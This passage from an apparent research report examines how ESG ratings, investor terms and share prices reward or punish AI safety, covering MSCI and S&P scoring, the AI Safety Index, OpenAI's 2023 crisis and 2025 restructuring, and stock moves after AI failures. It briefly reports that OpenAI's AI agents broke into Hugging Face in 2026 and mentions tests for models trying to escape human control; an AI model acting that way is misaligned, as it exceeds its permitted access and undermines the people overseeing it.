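The draft questions apply to every industry, so a soft drinks company that uses AI to plan deliveries would answer the same questions as a company that trains the most advanced models. The questions may become more demanding. S&P Global says it usually introduces a criterion with a low weight and simple questions, such as whether a policy exists, and drops questions when most companies get top scores on them. Later questions often cover targets, whether the company met them, and whose pay depends on them.

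MSCI grades companies from AAA to CCC. MSCI (2024) listed 33 "Key Issues" that could count toward the grade, from carbon emissions to executive pay, and none was about AI. The major revision of March 2026 did not add one, according to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026). The revision added and removed some indicators within the Key Issues, but the document does not list them, so an existing issue may now include an indicator about AI.

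In MSCI's ratings, AI governance would most likely count under Privacy & Data Security. MSCI gave points for a data protection policy, staff training, regular security audits, a plan for handling breaches, and a named committee or executive in charge. Some of this evidence is harder to produce than a statement of principles. For full marks on certification, for example, a company needed recognized security certificates covering more than 80% of its own operations. But MSCI measured exposure by how much personal data a company handled, how often its kind of business suffered breaches, and how strict the privacy laws were, so the exposure score did not depend on whether the company's models could help someone build a biological weapon.

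Model testing would fit more naturally under product safety. A sample company report in a presentation by MSCI (2026) includes an indicator for the "extent of product testing capacity", alongside indicators for supplier training and quality certificates. None of the indicators in the sample mentions AI.

Sustainalytics scores the risk that remains after a company's efforts to manage it, so lower scores are better. A score of 40 or more means a "severe" risk that ESG problems will materially affect enterprise value. Sustainalytics assesses larger companies on 70 to 90 indicators of how well they manage their risks, according to its *Information Center for Issuers*. The main changes listed in its *ESG Risk Rating* (2024) added an issue on water and expanded coverage of cybersecurity, but did not add an issue on AI. Its *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* describes an issue focused on the safe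 handling of personal information.

ISS uses about 100 indicators per company, so the average indicator carries about 1% of the result. The topics in ISS's *Corporate Rating Methodology & Research Process* (2026) include product safety, data privacy, human rights and the board's oversight of risk, and AI could come up under any of them. Using ISS data from June 2026, Morgan Stanley's *AI Governance Report 2026* (2026) found that 24% of S&P 500 companies had at least three outside directors with AI skills, compared with 80% for information security. Board expertise is easy to count, but investors can't tell from it whether a board has ever asked to see a model's test results.

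Raters rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they can score a policy more easily than its effects. The asset manager Amundi finds that many companies now have ethical principles for AI but disclose little about their practical controls. A rater that gives points for the principles will therefore struggle to tell which companies follow them.

### How far AI could move a rating

MSCI published an illustration of how it scores privacy at a US consumer electronics company. Of the ten indicators, six have a weight of 11.7% and four have 7.5%. The company gets 10 out of 10 on all but two. It gets 5 for its measures against data breaches (11.7%) and 5 for its data protection programs for suppliers (7.5%):

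practices score = 10 − (11.7% × 5) − (7.5% × 5) = 9.0

MSCI then deducts 1.3 points for controversies, which leaves a management score of 7.7. The company's exposure to privacy risk is 8.5. The formula in the 2024 method combines the two, and gives the same result as the illustration:

Key Issue score = 7 − (exposure − management) = 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2

A company with higher exposure needs better management to get the same score.

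If MSCI replaced one of the 11.7% indicators with a question about AI governance, a company that went from zero to full marks on it would add 1.17 points to its privacy score. The effect on the whole rating depends on the weight of the privacy issue, and a Key Issue typically has a weight of 5% to 30% (MSCI, 2020). The table compares that gain with the maximum deduction of five points for controversies under the 2024 method.

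| Weight of the privacy issue | Full marks on an AI question | Largest controversy deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| 15% | +0.18 | −0.75 |
| 30% | +0.35 | −1.50 |

Finally, MSCI rescales the total against the company's industry. If scores in an industry ranged from 3 to 7 out of 10, rescaling would multiply every difference by 2.5, and the AI question, at a weight of 15%, would be worth about 0.44 points. Each of the seven letter grades covers about 1.43 points, so full marks on AI would raise the grade of fewer than one company in three. The largest controversy deduction would lower the score by almost 1.9 points, more than a full grade.

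A company therefore has much more to lose from a public scandal than it can gain from precautions. That is a reasonable incentive to avoid harms that recur and make the news, such as data leaks. It works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because raters can't deduct points for it until after it occurs.

S&P Global's new AI criterion can't move a score much either. The firm's *Industry Materiality Matrices* mentions a rule that new topics must enter at a lower weight, to keep companies' scores continuous. For comparison, its *Weights Overview* (2024) gave privacy 4% of a bank's score and climate strategy 10%. If AI had a weight of 2%, a company that went from zero to full marks on it would gain two points out of 100. S&P Global (2026) treats a change of ten points as notable, and only about 5% of companies moved that far between 2024 and 2025.

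### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts reviews public documents and companies' survey answers, then grades each developer from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means having a credible plan to keep control of AI systems that are at least as capable as people.

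In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety.

Alphabet, Google's parent, could do well on one assessment and poorly on the other. With its AI principles, yearly reports and board risk committee, it would probably earn most of the credit on S&P's draft policy question. The index's expert panel looked at some of the same documents, but it also judged whether Google tests its models for dangerous abilities, how good the tests are, and what Google would do if a model failed them. Meta has also published a safety framework, and its low grade suggests the panel gave limited credit for having one.

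The two kinds of assessment mostly measure different risks. MSCI describes its ratings as an opinion of how companies manage "financially relevant" risks, and Sustainalytics defines its bands by the effect on a company's value. The index assesses the risk of harm to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so even a perfect measure of financial risk would leave out most of that harm.

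This explanation fits S&P and ISS less well. S&P Global says it considers a company's impact on society as well as its finances. ISS also applies "double materiality", which means harm to others can count against a company, as can harm to its own value. Even MSCI, according to its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*, weights a Key Issue partly by how much an industry contributes to the underlying harm, compared with other industries, and by how soon the harm may occur. If MSCI created a Key Issue for catastrophic AI risk, developers of advanced models would score very high on contribution to the harm. At these firms, the choice of questions limits the role of catastrophic risk at least as much as the rating's stated purpose does.

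MSCI also grades companies against their industry, while the panel grades them against its own standard. If every developer had a poor plan for controlling advanced AI, all of them could get a D in the index, but one would still have the best MSCI score in its industry.

The index has weaknesses as an investment tool. It covers only a handful of developers, leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, and depends on the judgment of a small panel chosen by an organization with strong views about AI. It also provides little information about the many companies that use AI without building it, where Amundi thinks a large part of investors' social risk lies.

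Investors can also assess companies themselves. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) describes a framework and toolkit, released that April, for judging how much AI matters to a company and questioning the company about specific risks. This takes more work than buying a score, but it lets investors ask for evidence the company hasn't published.

### Disagreement and the cost of capital

ESG raters often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six raters using data from 2014. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

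In one study, 56% of the disagreement between ESG raters came from measurement, or using different evidence for the same topic. Another 38% came from scope, or which topics they included, and only 6% came from the weights. If AI follows this pattern, a company's score will depend more on whether a rater looks for an AI policy or for test results than on whether it gives AI a weight of 2% or 5%. Pfaff and Utermarck (2026), in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, still treat the divergence between raters as an open question.

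A company's grade can also change because the rater revises its method. In simulations of its 2026 revision, MSCI found that 37% of companies would get a different grade. The new method alone accounted for about 26 percentage points, and new data for the other 11. About a quarter of all rated companies would therefore move up or down without doing anything differently, so it is risky to read a changed grade as a change in a company's conduct.

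Ratings would give companies a strong reason to invest in safety if a better grade made capital much cheaper. MSCI's *ESG and the Cost of Capital* (Lodh, 2020) found that, among large companies in developed markets, capital cost an average of 6.16% for the top-scoring fifth on MSCI's ratings and 6.55% for the bottom-scoring fifth. But MSCI sells the ratings, and the gap does not show that the ratings caused it. Stable, profitable companies can borrow cheaply and afford staff to write the policies that raters look for.

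Even if the ratings caused the whole gap in the cost of capital, a company would save very little through AI governance. If the best and worst fifths of companies are six points apart on MSCI's ten-point scale, each point would lower the cost of capital by 0.065 percentage points, and the 0.44 points from the AI question would lower it by about 0.03 percentage points. On $100 billion of capital, that is about $29 million a year. A leading AI company could easily lose more than that by delaying a major model for a few days.

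Other research points to limited effects. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2022) found that ESG funds sold shares in companies that MSCI downgraded and that those shares did worse over the long run. Upgrades had a slower and weaker effect. Companies did not significantly change their capital spending after upgrades or downgrades, and they improved their ESG practices only in governance. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated that ethical investors change the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because other investors readily buy what they sell.

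### AI companies without sustainability reports

These effects have probably weakened with the retreat from ESG. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public without having published a sustainability report, disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions or promised to reach net zero. Anthropic had joined a coalition that pays for carbon removal. By contrast, ExxonMobil has published sustainability reports for years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all report their emissions and have net-zero goals, although those four companies' emissions are rising as they build data centers.

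Raimonde and Maxwell write that investors would have objected to this silence not long ago, but many have gone quiet on climate. Legal requirements may now achieve more than investors have. California's SB 253, due to take effect from November 2026, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. This may leave out a large part of the emissions of AI developers that rent much of their computing power, since emissions from a supplier's data centers usually fall into a separate category.

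Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two companies in the AI Safety Index, publish long reports on the tests they run on new models, including tests for catastrophic risks such as a model helping with biological weapons or trying to escape human control. But they disclose almost nothing in the format that ESG raters are used to. A rater that kept to its standard indicators could mark them down for missing documents and give them no credit for the tests.

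None of the four firms appears to have published an ESG rating of Anthropic yet. Anthropic could seek a score from S&P, which lets companies complete its questionnaire without an invitation. The other raters will probably cover Anthropic if it joins the major stock indexes. Its model testing may matter less to MSCI than its voting structure, because governance makes up at least a third of every MSCI rating and ownership and control is one of the Key Issues. The voting structure described in Anthropic's prospectus gives public shareholders almost no control, partly to protect the company's mission. A structure meant to help Anthropic put safety first could therefore lower its ESG rating.

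## OpenAI's investors and its nonprofit control, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI also designed its structure to protect its mission from its investors. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors accepted a cap on their profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no investor had the right to stop it. The board reinstated him five days later. Later investors made much of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure.

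### The terms investors accepted

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power, and the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2019) required every investor to agree that the company's charter, a statement of its principles for developing AI, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI also warned that it might merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, even if that meant paying investors nothing.

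Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors, and press reports in 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft held an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell its own, and could take part in "major decisions" that affected this business. Its rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI),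 meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

### Five days in November

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that most of OpenAI's venture investors had invested that April at a $29 billion valuation. Their deal gave them a share of future profits but little leverage and no control.

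These investors, who included Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital, had few good options. Several firms pushed for Altman's return, and some explored suing the board. A lawsuit would have been hard to win because investors had agreed in writing to put the mission ahead of their money. Some considered writing down their stakes to zero, according to GZERO Media.

Thrive had another source of leverage because it was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and the buyers had not yet paid. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the April figure. By Sunday, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) was citing a report that the deal was in doubt.

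The employees therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back. The Information put the sale at up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.4 million each on average. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Some probably signed out of loyalty, or because the board had explained so little, so the letter doesn't show how much the money mattered.

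Microsoft made the threat believable. Late on Sunday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI lab, and Microsoft offered jobs to the rest of the staff. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified in 2026 that he had feared a mass departure and had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google.

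Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. In ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, a lawyer for Musk calls the company "instrumental" in the reinstatement, while Nadella denies having demanded it. But Microsoft didn't need to demand anything, because once the staff had somewhere else to work, the board faced losing the organization it was supposed to control.

The board reinstated Altman late on Tuesday, November 21. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company. The share sale soon resumed at the same $86 billion valuation. The investor Vinod Khosla said OpenAI was "the same or better off" compared with before the dismissal.

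Microsoft also had some influence over the new board. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board was free to ignore his advice.

### How Microsoft's shares moved

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so Microsoft's share price was the closest measure of the market's reaction. The table combines information from CNN's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), Windows Central's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high as rumors swirl* (2023) and TradingView's *Microsoft Stock Floats Close to Record After Sam Altman Returns*.

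| Day in November 2023 | Events at OpenAI | Microsoft's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman | Down 1.7% |
| Monday 20 | Microsoft has hired Altman; staff threaten to follow | Up 2.1%, to a record close of $377.44 |
| Tuesday 21 | The board reinstates Altman late at night | A high of $378.74 in the morning, then a dip |
| Wednesday 22 | Altman is back in charge | Close to the record |

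Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, credits Nadella with a gain nearly five times as large as Microsoft's whole investment in OpenAI. But that calculation starts from Friday's close, after the shares had already fallen. From Thursday's close to Monday's, they rose by only about 0.4%:

(1 − 0.017) × (1 + 0.021) = 1.004

These price changes are also not adjusted for movements in the wider market. The pattern is consistent with shareholders caring mainly about Microsoft's access to OpenAI's people and technology. On Friday that access looked uncertain, and by Monday Microsoft seemed likely to keep it even if OpenAI collapsed. Shareholders didn't know the board's reasons, so the price changes can't be used to judge what they thought of them.

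### Why the board acted

The testimony in 2026 was mostly about whether the directors could trust Altman, although many people had understood the crisis as a fight between safety and profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), for instance, described a conflict partly over how to build AI smarter than humans.

At other directors' request, Sutskever had prepared a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board relied on it in part when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was "no one single cause", Newsday reported. Tasha McCauley, also a director, listed lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief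 says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Safety was part of this, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't believe its chief executive. Sutskever's report also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". McCauley said the directors doubted their oversight was meaningful just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

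But none of these witnesses described investors resisting a board order to delay a product because the delay would cost them money. Nadella said he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors when he asked. Investors fought the loss of a chief executive and, very probably, most of the staff, and would likely have done so whatever the board's reason. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a board that held back a dangerous model and explained why.

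### Money with conditions attached

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round that Thrive led and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control. The investors' contracts are private, and press reports of the terms differ:

- Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years.
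- ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, citing Reuters, gave this right only to some investors, who could also use it to renegotiate.
- The Peak, citing the New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt.

Any of these terms would have put OpenAI under heavy pressure. It had already spent about $7 billion training models that year, so it would have struggled to repay $6.6 billion from its own cash.

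SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, attached a similar condition to a much larger investment. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement to invest up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that SoftBank would pass on to other investors. SoftBank paid the first $7.5 billion of its own money in April 2025. According to a report cited by Verdict, its board later approved the remaining $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete a restructuring that would allow an eventual stock market listing.

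OpenAI (2025) announced in May that its nonprofit would stay in control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It still planned to abolish the profit caps and give everyone ordinary stock. The company argued that the caps had made sense when one developer might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many competitors.

The Information reported that OpenAI argued this plan would fulfill its promises to Thrive and SoftBank, and that the company's investors generally wanted it to go public. SoftBank seems to have agreed, since it paid the $22.5 billion on December 26, two months after the restructuring, according to RTTNews' *SoftBank Completes $22.5 Bln Second Closing Investment In OpenAI*. Investors apparently cared more about uncapped returns and a way to sell their shares than about removing the nonprofit. They may also have concluded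 that the attorneys general would never allow its removal.

### What a profit cap costs

The first-round cap had no effect while OpenAI was small. Suppose an investor paid $50 million for 5% of the company when it was worth $1 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* describes an investment by Khosla on these terms. With a cap of 100 times, the investor could never receive more than $5 billion:

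payout = the smaller of (5% × OpenAI's value) and $5 billion

The table is based on the generous assumptions that the investor's 5% stake never shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares and that the investor can cash out at each valuation.

| OpenAI's value | 5% without a cap | With the cap | Lost to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 billion (April 2023) | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion | Nothing |
| $86 billion (late 2023) | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | Nothing |
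| $157 billion (2024) | $7.9 billion | $5 billion | 36% |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $25 billion | $5 billion | 80% |
| $850 billion (2026) | $42.5 billion | $5 billion | 88% |

The cap on this stake takes effect at a valuation of $100 billion, which OpenAI passed between the 2023 share sale and the 2024 funding round. Any gain on the stake above that level goes to the nonprofit.

Later investors had lower caps but had also paid more for their shares. An investor who bought at a $157 billion valuation, with returns capped at seven times the investment, would have reached the limit when OpenAI was worth about $1.1 trillion. Even a limit that high matters to investors in a company with heavy losses. They accept a large chance of failure because a success could be enormous, and a cap limits their gains from the biggest successes.

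The limit on returns was closer for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. A footnote added a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would double the figure in four years. By October 2025, Microsoft's stake in the restructured OpenAI was worth $135 billion.

A cap can also make an investor more cautious. Suppose OpenAI is worth $150 billion, and releasing a model early has a 90% chance of doubling that value and a 10% chance of ruining the company. Without a cap, the 5% investor's stake is worth $7.5 billion, and an early release raises its expected value to $13.5 billion (90% of $15 billion). With the cap, the stake is worth $5 billion even if OpenAI doubles in value, so an early release lowers its expected value to $4.5 billion (90% of $5 billion), and the investor does better by waiting. Removing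 the caps made OpenAI easier to fund but gave its early investors more reason to favor risk.

### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the new stakes as 26% for the foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

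In exchange, the foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares, which pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Because most of the caps were private, outsiders can't calculate how much value moved from the nonprofit to investors, but some think it was too much. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Delaware's attorney general hired her own financial adviser to analyze the deal and did not object to it.

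Besides uncapped returns, Microsoft obtained the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration. The nonprofit therefore lost a way to keep its most powerful technology from its largest investor.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares rose more than 2% that day. Because so many terms were announced at once, the rise can't be attributed to the end of the caps.

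The nonprofit kept its formal control, largely because of the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under the final terms, the nonprofit foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

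On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Unlike directors bound by *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, they don't have to justify a delay by its benefit to the company's long-term value. Investors knew this when they invested tens of billions of dollars.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to give the state at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction in its special voting rights. The memorandum doesn't give the state a veto, but the notice gives it time to go to court. The memorandum also leaves the foundation's board free to give up its controlling shares one day.

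It is less certain whether the directors would use these powers. At first, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and OpenAI had a year to move a second director off the Group's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but its quick reversal supports his doubts. Investors may have accepted strong safety powers in 2025 partly because they didn't expect the board to use them.

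### The delayed listing

The end of the caps opened the way to a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, after a $122 billion funding round that valued it at roughly $850 billion, according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026). That month, Altman reportedly told staff to expect a listing within a year.

On September 11, Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) notes that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just left the industry and publicly warned about its dangers.

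However, OpenAI had been moving toward delaying its listing for other reasons. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that advisers recommended waiting because technology markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had performed weakly after its listing. Altman also wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

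The safety explanation and the financial one also overlap. Shares sold during a public panic about AI would probably fetch a lower price, so even a chief executive who cared only about money might have waited. The delay didn't slow OpenAI's product releases. The day before the interview, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for banks.

The delay mainly hurt existing investors, who had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and had to wait longer to sell, as Garfinkle (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in one day on the report that the listing might slip. That is the clearest price reaction to the delay, but the reasons given at the time were markets and valuation, so it doesn't show investors punishing caution. SoftBank was also unusually exposed. It expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion,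 and in July it borrowed $10 billion to pay for one instalment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

AI-related shares also fell on the first trading day after Altman's interview. But Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace of AI development the same weekend, so the effect of Altman's remark can't be isolated. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that the analyst Gil Luria doubted investors would necessarily mind such calls unless companies stopped training models, buying computing power and planning listings. OpenAI had postponed its listing but had not promised to stop training models or buying computing power.

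There is even less evidence about how OpenAI's investors responded to the company's safety failures. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. No major investor appears to have publicly sold its stake, withheld money or demanded new safety terms in response.

That silence may reflect contracts more than opinions. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company committed $30 billion in February, subject to customary closing conditions, and planned to pay the last $10 billion on October 1. Even if SoftBank was worried, it might have had no right to refuse the payment. An investor negotiating a new round could ask for safety terms, as Thrive and SoftBank asked for a restructuring, but OpenAI was under less pressure to agree after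 raising $122 billion.

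## Share prices after AI failures

OpenAI has no public share price, so outsiders could not track its investors' daily reactions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Listed companies have had AI failures too. If their shares reliably fell afterward, managers would have a financial reason to spend money on preventing them.

Alphabet has had the clearest falls. Investors there seem to have worried much more about losing customers to rivals than about anyone being harmed.

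### Alphabet's falls

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new rival to ChatGPT, with a sample answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A different telescope had taken them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on February 8, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023).

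Alphabet's shares closed down 7.7% and the S&P 500 closed down 1.1%, according to The Star's *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (2023). Subtracting the market's return leaves an abnormal return of about −6.6%, or $86 billion. A fall this large would rarely happen by chance, even though the share often moves 2% a day independently of the market.

The wrong answer hurt nobody. Google also disappointed investors that day with a presentation that gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's functions the day before. Coulter and Bensinger quote the analyst Gil Luria, who said Google had been scrambling to catch up and had rushed its announcement as a result. Investors were therefore punishing Google at least partly for being slow, and a company that wanted to avoid the same reaction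 might well decide to move faster. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing.

Google paused the image feature of its Gemini model on February 22, 2024, after users found that it was producing inaccurate historical images that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. Alphabet's shares then fell 5.4% over several days while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*.

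The abnormal return of −5.1% is weaker evidence than the Bard figure because it built up over about four trading days. If a share's unexplained daily swing is 2%, its typical swing over four days is twice as large:

2% × √4 = 4%

The fall would have to reach about 8% to be statistically significant. Much of the actual fall came on the Monday after the pause, when the shares dropped by as much as 4.4%. Testing Monday alone could give a more impressive result, but the analyst would be choosing that day with the prices already known.

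The pause was also a small act of restraint, so the shares may have fallen because investors disliked the faulty images, the decision to withdraw them, or both. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* attributed the fall to fears for the search business. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, warned that such problems could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" and help its competitors.

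Alphabet's shares fell by nearly as much in July 2026, although no harm had occurred. Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by several months to improve its performance, particularly at writing software. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reported an afternoon fall of 4.5%. The S&P 500 ended that day down 0.5%, according to CME Group.

| Event | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Difference | What investors seemed to fear |
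|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's error, February 8, 2023 | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.6 points | Losing search users to Microsoft |
| Pause of Gemini's images, from February 22, 2024 | −5.4% | −0.3% | −5.1 points | Unreliable products, losing search users |
| Delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, July 16, 2026 | −4.5% (afternoon) | −0.5% | −4.0 points | Falling behind in AI |

Comparing Alphabet with the Nasdaq, an index with more technology companies, reduces the first difference to 6.0 points and the third to 3.0.

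None of this shows whether the losses lasted. Alphabet was worth about $1.3 trillion before the Bard error and $1.8 trillion when it paused Gemini's image generation, so its shares had more than recovered. But a year of other news came in between, so nobody can tell what Alphabet would have been worth without the error.

### Meta's chatbots and OpenAI's backers

Meta's case involved much more serious harm. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages. Senators called for an investigation.

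The most likely financial cost to Meta was a fine, a settlement or stricter regulation. The company was worth nearly $2 trillion, so a penalty of $5 billion, the amount it paid US regulators over privacy in 2019, would have been about 0.25% of its value. Its shares could easily move several times as much on an ordinary day. Even if investors correctly estimated every legal consequence, the effect would not be detectable in a one-day return, and a steady share price would not be evidence that they thought the conversations were harmless.

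OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public on July 21, 2026. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes AI executives and experts in safety and policy pressing the company for a fuller account. The share prices of Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's listed backers, are poor measures of how investors judged the incident.

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). If the break-in had reduced OpenAI's $850 billion valuation by 5%, SoftBank's stake would have lost about $5.5 billion. SoftBank was worth roughly $215 billion in late June, so its shares should have fallen by about 2.6%. Microsoft's larger stake would have lost at most $11.5 billion, around half a percent or less of Microsoft's multitrillion-dollar market value.

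A 2.6% fall is hard to notice at SoftBank, whose shares dropped by about 13% or more during the day at least three times between June and November 2026:

- On June 26, after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, they were down 13.8% while Japan's Nikkei index was down more than 4%. The figures come from a Chinese market report, 券商中国's *利空突袭，万亿巨头，突然跳水！啥情况？* (2026). The difference is about ten points, but AI shares were also falling elsewhere in Asia because Apple had raised its prices.
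- On September 14 they fell by as much as 13% as investors sold AI shares amid calls for a slowdown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*.
- On November 20 they fell by as much as 16.6% in a general decline of Asian technology shares.

*OpenAI's Hugging Face oopsie, China's new AI restrictions, Microsoft-Mistral deal* (Nusca, 2026) covered both the break-in and a deal between Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral. An event study of Microsoft's shares that week would have to separate the effects of the two events.

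There is no good evidence either way on whether the break-in cost OpenAI's listed backers anything. A lower valuation in OpenAI's next funding round would be more direct evidence, though by then investors would have many other things to consider.

### What event studies have found

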